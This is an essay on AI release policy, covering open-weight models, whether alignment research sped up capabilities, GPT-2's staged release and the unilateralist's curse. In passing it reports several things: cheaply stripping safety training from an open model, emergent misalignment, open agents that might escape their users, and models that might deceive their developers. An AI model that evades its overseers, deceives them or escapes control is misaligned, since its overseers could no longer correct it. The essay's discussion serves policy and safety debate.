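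But CSET's study gives less support to Millidge's claim about capabilities. CSET sorted the research into eight kinds of use and found that five were possible only with weights, including further training to expand a model's knowledge, compressing models to make them more efficient, combining models, and measuring how they run on different hardware. Those are mostly ways to make AI more capable or cheaper. The five did not include interpretability and fine-tuning, the uses that matter most to Millidge, because some closed APIs allow limited versions of them. About half the open-model papers had authors at companies.

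Alignment research can also be useful for capabilities. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, but also work on selecting better training data and on information retrieval. In 2022, an EleutherAI member restated the group's case in the comments on a LessWrong post about AI acceleration by Hobbhahn and Räuker. Someone replied with a version of the capabilities objection, agreeing that an open model helps safety research but pointing out that researchers who don't care about alignment can use it too. There are many more of those researchers, and even in 2026, safety papers made up only 8.3% of those accepted at the two leading machine-learning conferences counted so far that year.

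Millidge can still argue that the leading companies do the capabilities work he fears most, and they already have their own weights. Withholding an open model would stop alignment researchers elsewhere from doing their experiments, but it would also stop many outside researchers from making AI more capable. His argument is therefore strongest when the open model is well behind the frontier and the leading companies learn little from outsiders' capabilities work.

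### Are smaller models enough?

The Pythia study is good evidence for open weights but weak evidence for releasing large models, because one of its models had only 70 million parameters, 2,500 times fewer than GPT-3. If important alignment methods can come from models that small, researchers might not need larger ones, and developers could keep their best models private.

Millidge doubted that GPT-2 would be enough in general, but he had some sympathy with this argument. If everyone could coordinate, he would have preferred a pause around GPT-3's level so that researchers could learn as much as possible before moving on. He blamed the companies, rather than open-source developers, for going much further.

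Emergent misalignment offers a more direct test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The consistent cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally had worse misalignment. Someone who studied only small models could have concluded that the problem was rare. But other teams have produced it in several model families with different training data, so size may matter less than this result suggests. A reasonable compromise is to develop a method on a small model, then check it on a large one, much as Bau's group did with GPT-J.

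Publishing a large model doesn't ensure that outsiders have the computing power to study it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examined seven models, all with open weights because the study was about their internal representations. From each chosen release, the team used the largest model that would run on one A100, a high-end processor, and the biggest had 27 billion parameters. In 2022, Black and colleagues recognised this problem and offered to help researchers find computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B.

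### Could companies give researchers private access?

A company could let approved researchers inspect a closed model on its servers, or lend them the weights under a contract. Researchers could then study a frontier model without the company releasing it to everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes similar levels of access. It also cites a team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200, which is a good reason not to give everyone the weights of a dangerous model.

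Companies already offer a little of this access through fine-tuning APIs, and it is sometimes enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned their intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented most of the misalignment. Users of a closed API couldn't get the partly trained copies that show when to stop, but they could still remove 76.5% of the misalignment by making training change the model more gently. However, CSET found that closed APIs generally don't allow customised fine-tuning or a detailed look at a model's internals.

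Private access also depends on the company choosing the right people. Cunningham's project began with a thread on a public server, and one of the paper's five authors listed no institution. A company that asked for credentials might have turned some of the five away. It could also refuse researchers who were likely to embarrass it. Private access would also make it harder for others to check the results. It would be a good way to study models that are too dangerous to publish, but for weaker models it would probably reach far fewer people than publishing the weights would.

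### Would the companies make the discoveries anyway?

Anthropic was working on sparse autoencoders at about the same time as Cunningham's group. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites an Anthropic paper on them from October 2023, the month after the group's Pythia paper appeared, and another from May 2024 that applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. The field would probably have had the method without Pythia, but open weights let people outside Anthropic try it, criticise it and find other uses for it.

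Millidge accepted that the companies contribute more per person and can develop a successful idea much faster than anyone else. This weakens his comparison of a few hundred employees with thousands of outsiders, since a small team with a frontier model may matter more than many students with old ones. But the two groups depend on each other. Google's researchers built Gemma Scope for outsiders to use, and Cunningham's team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe what it had found in Pythia.

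### Millidge's conditions in 2026

Millidge said his view depended on open models staying well behind those of the leading companies. He would change his mind if open models overtook the companies' models and pushed the frontier forward themselves, or if open-source developers released the code for capable agents (AI systems that act on their own) that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet.

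Open models have not taken over the frontier. Estimates of their lag range from several months to the roughly one year given in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Millidge also worried that an open model close to the frontier, with a lot of undiscovered ability, might improve faster than its closed rivals because so many people would be experimenting with it. This concern is more serious with a gap of months than it was in 2023, when he thought open models had not gone far beyond GPT-3.

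It's harder to judge whether open agents could survive on their own. Casper and colleagues warn that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them to be as harmful as possible and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was testing its own models, and the result doesn't show whether an agent built on them could escape and keep itself running. There is no clear evidence that any open agent can do this yet. If closed models reached that point first, as Millidge expected, open models might follow within about a year, given the current gap. Developers would have to stop releasing their strongest models before then, because they can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

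## The view that openness and public alignment discussion speed up AI more than they help safety

Many of EleutherAI's critics worked on alignment themselves and shared its members' fears about advanced AI, but thought the group was adding to the danger. They argued that training and releasing large models is capabilities research, even if the developers hope it will help safety. Public warnings about AGI can also persuade ambitious people that AGI is possible and that they should build it first. More recently, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that people who entered the field to make AI safe did much of the work that advanced the frontier. If he is right, attracting another alignment researcher doesn't always help safety.

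### Training models is capabilities work

Leahy once asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and other long-term dangers, to support EleutherAI. A member of the fund later said online that it turned him down because EleutherAI's work seemed to be mostly capabilities research, but told him it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research.

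The fund objected to the project, not to the people it had brought together. By Leahy's account, the people and the project are hard to separate, because newcomers came for the models and heard about alignment afterwards. But a funder who thinks training large models is harmful won't want to pay for it as a way to find recruits, especially if it can pay the people already there to do something else.

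Hobbhahn and Räuker considered a more cautious version of the same trade-off. An alignment group might speed up AI a little, under controlled conditions, to test safety techniques on a stronger model. They thought even this was rather dangerous, and compared it with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The risk in both cases is a leak, and an open release goes further because the developer deliberately makes the model public.

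They also estimated, from a rough keyword search, that only about 1% of machine-learning papers in 2021 were about safety, so most researchers who could use an open model were working on something else. EleutherAI's best answer was that its models were too far behind the frontier for this to matter much.

Open Philanthropy later recommended its $2.6 million grant for EleutherAI's interpretability research. Biderman said getting the grant was very easy. She and Belrose spent about half an hour explaining their research agenda and another half-hour on what they wanted to do next, and she saw no sign that the foundation disliked EleutherAI.

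Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI is compatible with the Long-Term Future Fund's refusal. The grant was for three years of interpretability research, and by then EleutherAI had moved from building the largest open models to studying how models work, which is close to what the fund had offered to support. Leahy's side can still argue that the earlier models probably helped EleutherAI become a group worth funding.

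### Warnings that attracted builders

In 2010 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, ran the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. The institute's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was already warning that such AI could wipe out humanity. Demis Hassabis, who was setting up DeepMind, spoke at the summit that year and through it met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had been an early commenter on LessWrong and had given talks about the dangers of AGI.

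By 2015 Google owned DeepMind. In his first email to Elon Musk about what became OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope", where a person decides that an outcome is inevitable, stops worrying about contributing to it, and then helps bring it about sooner. One of Ngo's readers thought ambition better explained the email, in which case the warnings may have given Altman an argument for something he already wanted to do.

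OpenAI's founders planned to share their work widely. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the alignment community, objected in 2015, soon after they announced the company. He argued that a careful developer needs time to check that a very powerful system is under control, and that publishing the design takes away that time because the least careful developer can run it first. According to documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Hassabis cited Alexander's article when he challenged Musk about the plan. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to AGI, though he thought openness would help with recruitment until then.

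Alexander was writing about AGI, and his argument applies only weakly to GPT-J, which nobody needed to control the way they might need to control an AGI. EleutherAI agreed with him about the extreme case, since it had said it would not release a quadrillion-parameter model.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was describing one of his company's fiercest critics and gave no way to check the overall claim, but his specific examples are easier to judge. Hassabis and Legg already meant to build AGI when they met Thiel at the summit, so the meeting brought them money, perhaps earlier than they would have found it elsewhere, but not the idea. OpenAI's founders, however,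 said that worry about AGI was part of their reason for starting the company.

By the time EleutherAI began, ten years after the 2010 summit, at least two well-funded companies were openly trying to build AGI, so EleutherAI's public discussions were much less likely to give a future founder the idea. They could still have made AGI more exciting to the engineers on its server. Horace He remarked that some of these engineers mainly wanted to push AI research forward.

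It's also unclear what people who worried about AGI should have done instead. One reader asked Ngo whether they should have refused to talk publicly about superintelligence, or dismissed it as hype to put investors off, but didn't think they should have done either. Another suggested that people follow simple rules: say what they believe, spread important truths, and don't advance capabilities or start a company that does. Those rules would have allowed EleutherAI's reading groups but probably not its models.

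Ngo doesn't recommend silence either. He thinks the field spent too much effort on winning over prestigious people, and that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel published online, was much more successful at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment.

### How alignment researchers helped to make ChatGPT

Around 2018 several alignment researchers were looking for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, a problem they called scalable oversight. Paul Christiano wanted to combine many AI assistants, each trained to imitate a person, into a more capable system that would still be safe. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Jan Leike proposed using AI to help people evaluate other AIs.

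In practice, they spent much of their time on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people can't rate every answer, developers train a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Early experiments taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments. Later ones used language models and led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

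Ngo argues that someone with foresight who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. He makes the same argument about several other projects that researchers justified on safety grounds.

| Project | Safety reason | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Safety research needs a model that can discuss human values | The models behind OpenAI's later products |
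| RLHF and InstructGPT (OpenAI) | A first step towards scalable oversight | Models that follow instructions |
| WebGPT (OpenAI) | A model that can look things up will be more honest | Much of ChatGPT's code and its question-and-answer format |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Human judgements can make a chatbot better aligned | Methods that helped with Gemini |
| A general language assistant (Anthropic) | Researchers need a capable assistant to practise alignment on | The predecessor of Claude |

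Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the push for larger models at OpenAI. Christiano opposed it inside the company, as Ngo understands it, while Irving supported it. Irving recalled in Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger.

WebGPT gave a model access to the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, told colleagues that a model able to look up information would be more honest, which persuaded several alignment researchers to join him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". One of Schulman's colleagues commented under Ngo's post that they had objected at the time that the honesty argument was obviously weak, so at least some people at OpenAI saw this weakness before ChatGPT came out.

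Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't. At DeepMind, that would have been Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI. Hassabis and other senior people at DeepMind had expected AGI to come from agents learning in simulated worlds and had paid relatively little attention to GPT-2. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow. At Anthropic, it would have been Amodei and others who had left OpenAI. Each company could argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing because the others would go ahead, although people with the same worries were leading the work at all three. Ngo acknowledges that Anthropic did show some restraint by not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

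Much of this history comes from Ngo's memory and from conversations with people he doesn't name. He invited corrections and made some. For example, he had complained that Amodei wasn't willing to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve as they get bigger. He withdrew the complaint after readers replied that OpenAI had kept the paper private for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

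Measurements give some support to his wider claim that alignment and capabilities work overlap a great deal. A researcher behind the study *Safetywashing* reported under the same post that about half the safety benchmarks the team tested were highly correlated with general capability. These benchmarks included measures of how well a model matches human preferences. A developer can therefore raise a model's score on such a benchmark just by making the model more capable, and then present the result as progress on safety. The correlations don't show how much safety work speeds up capabilities.

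All the models in the table except GPT-2 were closed, so this history is at most weak evidence that open weights speed up AI. But it affects how we should count EleutherAI's recruits. Leahy counted four core members who went into alignment, regardless of how their work there affected capabilities. A recruit who went to a company to work on RLHF probably sped up AI much more than one who studied a small model's internal computations.

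### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF as a basic step toward better methods of oversight. He doubted that it had been very important to ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning, training the model on examples of good conversations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this defence. Ngo endorses Habryka's answer and gives two pieces of evidence that RLHF mattered. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Ngo says had no RLHF, gave some fairly unhinged answers.

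The InstructGPT result is less decisive than it looks. Ngo takes the larger model to be a version of GPT-3 that had already had supervised training, which would isolate the effect of RLHF. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the model only GPT-3. If it was the ordinary model, the result shows that InstructGPT's training as a whole worked very well, but not how much RLHF contributed, because the training also included examples written by people. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the same kind of raters who then judged it. Ngo later accepted that this could greatly reduce the apparent hundredfold advantage, but said his main point was that Christiano should have discussed the result.

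Hassabis's experience supports Ngo's view that RLHF was useful. Hassabis had expected the method to be too simple to work on Sparrow, but concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." It is still unclear whether supervised training would have been good enough to start the same rush of investment.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended RLHF as good research practice. If a team had gone straight to debate between AIs and found that it worked, he argued, they would not have known whether the improvement came from the debate or from training on human judgements, which RLHF also does. They would need to try the simpler method first to tell the difference. Ngo replies that the better methods mostly never followed. Anthropic, for instance, went on to replace much of the human feedback with AI feedback, and he doubts that the company can now reliably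 tell whether its models are deceiving it.

A reader pointed out to Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper about training models to summarise text. The researchers had noticed that the model's summaries get worse if it is trained too hard towards predicted human preferences, and had measured how much. Yudkowsky liked that they had looked for a failure before it could do any damage. Ngo said the praise moved him slightly towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

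### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF could have made AI progress more dangerous later by creating an overhang, an unused ability to make fast progress. For example, if developers hold back better training methods while computing power keeps growing, AI could improve very suddenly once they adopt those methods. It might be safer to use up the easy improvements while models are still weak.

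Christiano applied this to the cost of training. He would rather that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If companies could afford to spend $100 billion on a single model, a $1 billion starting point would let them quickly increase their spending a hundredfold, which might leave governments and alignment researchers very little time to react. From $10 billion, they could increase it only tenfold before having to wait for better chips or methods.

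Ngo thinks people used the overhang argument to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Usually, if someone makes progress earlier, others can build on it earlier. The overhang argument holds only if something else slows progress down later, and its supporters disagreed about what that would be. One person would speed up algorithms, assuming a shortage of chips would be the limit, while another would encourage investment, assuming the limit was something else. If people concerned about safety speed up every ingredient, nothing is left to slow progress down later.

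Hardware was the most plausible limit, because chip factories are expensive and take years to build. But impressive AI attracts money for hardware. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also recalls Altman arguing that faster progress towards AGI would reduce the hardware overhang. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

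Some alignment researchers now think AI systems could soon improve themselves rapidly through better software alone. Ngo argues that, if so, using up the spare hardware early would have brought this self-improvement closer without preventing a sudden jump.

A reader who defended the argument thought Ngo had misunderstood it. The reader said that earlier work would bring powerful AI sooner, which nobody denied, but that AI would then improve more slowly once it was close to being dangerous, because the world would have fewer chips at that earlier date. This would give people more time with models that are dangerous enough to take seriously but can't yet take over. Even AI that improves its own software would do so more slowly with fewer chips.

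That is a better argument than the one Ngo attacks, but it depends on timing. Another reader replied that self-improving AI now seems likely to arrive during the steepest growth in hardware investment. ChatGPT helped cause that growth, so the attempt to use up the overhang may have come at almost the worst time. Someone who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing now thought recent events counted against it, and doubted that delaying the language model boom by four years would have made later AI progress much faster. Marks, who agreed with most of Christiano's other reasons for working on RLHF, said the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

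The same reasoning could justify an open release, since many people experimenting with a weak model would use up the easy improvements early. EleutherAI didn't need this argument to defend releasing GPT-J, because it claimed the model would hardly speed up AI at all.

### Could the alignment community have done better?

Ngo complains that the alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did the opposite, and still trusts the people responsible. He isn't confident, though, that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

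One reader argued more simply that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. The reader also thought that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it, either because they didn't believe the warnings or because they hoped that winning would give them more influence over safety. On this view it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, since nobody has shown that a realistic alternative would have produced much more alignment research for each advance in capabilities. This is a good reply to Ngo's charge of bad judgement, but it concedes a large part of the case against public discussion, because it implies that every successful effort to publicise AGI leads some people to race towards it.

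*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a longer reply to Ngo, doubts that the community had enough influence to do what he wanted. It notes that people concerned about safety lost most of the big internal fights at OpenAI, and that most of the staff supported Altman when the board tried to remove him. A pact between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic might not have been enough either, because other developers were close behind. In July 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of AI capabilities.

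But a community with too little power to stop a race could still have avoided helping with it. Another reader argued that companies will fix problems that annoy their customers whether or not alignment researchers fix them first. Doing that work early gives everyone less time to think about problems that are harder to notice and have no commercial value. This is a strong objection to counting RLHF as a gain for safety. Someone answered that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is obvious enough for the world to agree on a pause, so early work on it isn't necessarily wasted.

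Marks thought that Ngo had counted the downsides of alignment research and assumed that its benefits were close to zero. Today's models do much less damage than they could, which he thought was mostly because they refrain from it. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Marks works for one of the companies Ngo criticises, but he said he would rethink his career if someone showed that this kind of research had made things worse overall. Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, and attributed most of that to luck.

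Keeping ideas private has drawbacks too. In early 2023, members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them a scratchpad to think in. They published none of them, and one member recalled that the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. The member believed that publishing would probably have made the group larger and better known. It is also unclear how much such restraint helps. One of the people who pushed hardest for EleutherAI to keep quiet about chain-of-thought prompting now doubts that staying quiet made a difference, and isn't sure they would do the same again. Spreading the technique could arguably have caused harm, but other people were likely to discover it anyway.

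People disagree about Ngo's posts partly because they compare the alignment community with different alternatives. One participant thought it implausible that AI would be better aligned today, at the same level of capability, if the community had never existed, but plausible that it would be if the same people had stayed out of capabilities work and away from the AGI companies. For EleutherAI, the closest equivalent to the second alternative is the Long-Term Future Fund's proposal, with some of the same people doing alignment research and nobody paying them to train bigger models. The founders were probably committed enough to do that. It's much less clear that Purohit, who came to the server because he wanted GPT-3, would have joined them.

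## The view that each release should be decided case by case

On this view, whether to publish a model or idea depends on how much it would help safety research, what harm it could do, and how soon somebody else would publish the same thing. Connor Leahy judged each release separately. A year before he co-founded EleutherAI, he trained a copy of an OpenAI model and decided not to publish it. He later defended the release of GPT-J, then ran a company that kept its research private by default.

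### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it studied how people were using the smaller versions.

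OpenAI also arranged for four outside research groups to study GPT-2. A group at Cornell University surveyed people, who rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest versions made it more willing to release the full one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. It admitted that it would struggle to detect misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

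The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides of whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argues that restricting access makes sense for only some dangerous technologies, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replies that access to AI isn't good in itself, and that what people use AI for matters more as the technology grows more powerful.

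By November, the delay offered very little protection. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that determined people could have replicated the full model, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and published smaller versions.

Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time, looked back on the decision five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, reports Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

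A staged release also fails if the weights leak between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI first offered only on its own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later, too soon for serious research on the model's social effects, which takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

Outside testers may also hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer decides who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

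### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

Leahy was a student at the Technical University of Munich in 2019. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 trying to reproduce the full GPT-2, using processors that Google lent him for free. In June he announced that he would publish the result on 1 July. He explained why in an essay of about 11,000 words, and asked anyone who disagreed to try to persuade him not to.

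Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. Leahy learned that the company had debated its decision much more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI.

Leahy gave his reasons in a second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, six days after the first. He stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers needed to agree on safety norms before then. He argued that ridiculing or overtaking anyone who delayed a release would lead to a race to the bottom. He wanted people to respect each other's safety concerns even when those concerns later proved wrong.

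Leahy's copy was worse than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He said this had tempted him to release it, since it removed most of the safety worries, and that his decision to withhold it was mostly symbolic, meant to show good faith before someone else succeeded. One reader suspected that he had changed his mind because important people took him seriously, and asked whether it was good for only well-funded organisations to have the best models. Another replied that the hour with OpenAI had not changed his decision, so status was unlikely to be the main reason.

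Students at Brown University published a similar model that August, partly to show that it could be done. Leahy's restraint didn't keep copies of GPT-2 off the internet, and OpenAI found little sign of harm from them. This shows that one person's restraint achieves little if others publish anyway. It doesn't refute Leahy's argument, which was about how people would treat a later and more dangerous model.

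### EleutherAI's limits

Leahy's argument about norms seems to count against EleutherAI's first project, an open copy of GPT-3, because OpenAI was keeping that model's weights private too. EleutherAI answered that withholding such a model could not keep it from dangerous people for long. OpenAI had estimated that it was at most about six months ahead of anyone copying GPT-3, and EleutherAI listed six other large models that companies and research groups had already built. EleutherAI also thought the most dangerous 1% of users would probably do more than 99% of the damage. It expected those users to get the technology whatever EleutherAI did, so it preferred to let everyone else study the models and prepare.

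This reasoning applies only to models that other people already have or could soon build. EleutherAI had said it would not release a model larger than any built before, and Leahy later said the same about one that outperformed the best existing models.

The group also held back some ideas. An infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* notes that people often use the term without defining it. In AI safety, it often means an idea that would help developers reach AGI sooner. EleutherAI at first treated chain-of-thought prompting as an infohazard, but later published it.

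This did not necessarily contradict EleutherAI's earlier argument that hiding language models was futile. OpenAI had already described how to build GPT-3, whereas Leahy believed nobody else had found chain-of-thought prompting yet. Keeping quiet about it could at least have delayed its spread, though probably not by much.

It is also hard to keep secrets on a public chat server. Leahy thought EleutherAI's members had done extremely well under the circumstances, but this difficulty was one reason he wanted stricter rules at his next organisation.

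### Conjecture's default of secrecy

Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, after several alignment researchers outside the company, including Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Leo Gao, had commented on it. The policy divided projects into secret, private and public. Each secret or private project needed a document listing who knew about it and what they were free to mention. A coordinator, initially Leahy, had access to every project. Another version of the rules, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, sets out who would succeed him. If asked directly, staff were supposed to say that they were keeping some things hidden and explain why.

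Leahy wanted Conjecture to keep each result inside the company until someone had considered the risks, because nobody can take back an idea after publishing it. He compared this policy to wearing a seat belt. He still expected Conjecture to publish most of its work, including much or perhaps all of its interpretability research. Conjecture also kept its models private by default, though it might release one after consulting outside alignment researchers.

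Leahy wanted people to lose "zero social capital" when they suggested keeping something secret. He had heard that safety teams at DeepMind opposed publishing the company's Chinchilla paper, which showed developers how to train better models with the same computing power, and that capabilities researchers pushed back hard. His account is second-hand, but the problem is plausible, because a researcher who objects to a paper may annoy the colleagues who wrote it, and they may later influence the researcher's promotion. Leahy said that objecting should not affect anyone's job prospects at Conjecture.

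Anthropic has described a similar approach. It considers no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighs each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

One reader complained that Conjecture's policy was mainly a procedure. It listed five kinds of information to treat as hazardous by default, but otherwise left the judgement to the project leads and the coordinator. Outsiders therefore couldn't use it to predict, for instance, whether Conjecture would have published chain-of-thought prompting. Other organisations could follow the same procedure and reach a different answer, and an idea becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it.

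### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five groups could each release the same model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each group cares about the public good and thinks carefully, but has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that the release is a good idea. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one group releases the model is therefore:

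1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The risk rises with the number of groups, even though each of them is as careful as before.

| Groups able to release the model | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and gave a more general version. They write V for the true value of an action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each group estimates V with some random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. A group wrongly goes ahead if its error is large enough to make a harmful action look good, which has this probability:

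p = 1 − F(−V)

If N groups decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One group then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead, but with four groups the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

The problem arises even when the groups' errors are evenly balanced between optimism and pessimism, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

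Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before acting, which is roughly what Leahy did with his copy of GPT-2. This is harder when the dispute is about whether to publish information. EleutherAI couldn't ask the whole field whether to publish chain-of-thought prompting without telling everyone about it.

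A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring stronger evidence before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true value of an action and each group's error in estimating it both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one group can act, it should go ahead when its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

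### When the calculation misleads

The 67% figure assumes that the five groups make their mistakes independently, but AI developers read the same papers, and many alignment researchers know one another. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release would be 20%, the same as for one group. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between. Shared assumptions can also make agreement look more reassuring than it is, because five groups that trust the same expert haven't checked the question independently.

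The calculation also assumes that the release is harmful. If a release is good and each group has an 80% chance of recognising this, it will almost certainly happen, and having several groups able to act helps. Nobody knows in advance whether a release is good or harmful, and people still disagreed about GPT-J after it came out.

The harm from a release also depends on whether something similar is already public. The first open copy of a dangerous model may do great harm, but the fifth may add very little to it. The curse therefore applies more to a model that exceeds everything publicly available than to a copy of an existing one, which is roughly the distinction EleutherAI made.

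*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection. Bostrom and colleagues, it notes, doubted whether history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. It adds that society discourages people from acting alone, with penalties ranging from social pressure and loss of funding to prison, so some extra boldness may bring things closer to the right balance. One reader replied that history is a poor guide if new technologies can do irreversible damage. Another suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own opinions but consulting others' before important steps.

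The model also assumes that everyone is trying to do good. But a company may keep an AI model private to protect its profits, and an open-source group may release one for prestige. Neither motive is an honest mistake about safety, and asking everyone to be more cautious wouldn't necessarily correct either one.

The curse can also stop useful releases if anyone can block them. Leahy said Conjecture would publish a result if everyone agreed that it was a good alignment tool. Suppose five people have to approve a useful paper, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that someone blocks it is also about 67%. Conjecture's written policy avoided this by leaving decisions to a few people, but that makes each person's mistakes matter more. A group that wants people to raise concerns freely should probably let them object without giving each of them a veto.

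### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy makes it harder to judge releases one at a time. To decide whether delaying GPT-2's release would achieve anything, OpenAI needed to know whether other laboratories would soon have similar models and when they would publish them. It didn't know this before it announced GPT-2. Even afterwards, it could find out little about most attempts to copy the model, because researchers usually keep results private until they publish a paper. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI organisations find ways to talk to one another before publication.

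Private sharing can reduce these drawbacks, but it is slow. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each group that wanted to study the larger versions of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models. They also warned that adding more partners would make a leak more likely, and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power.

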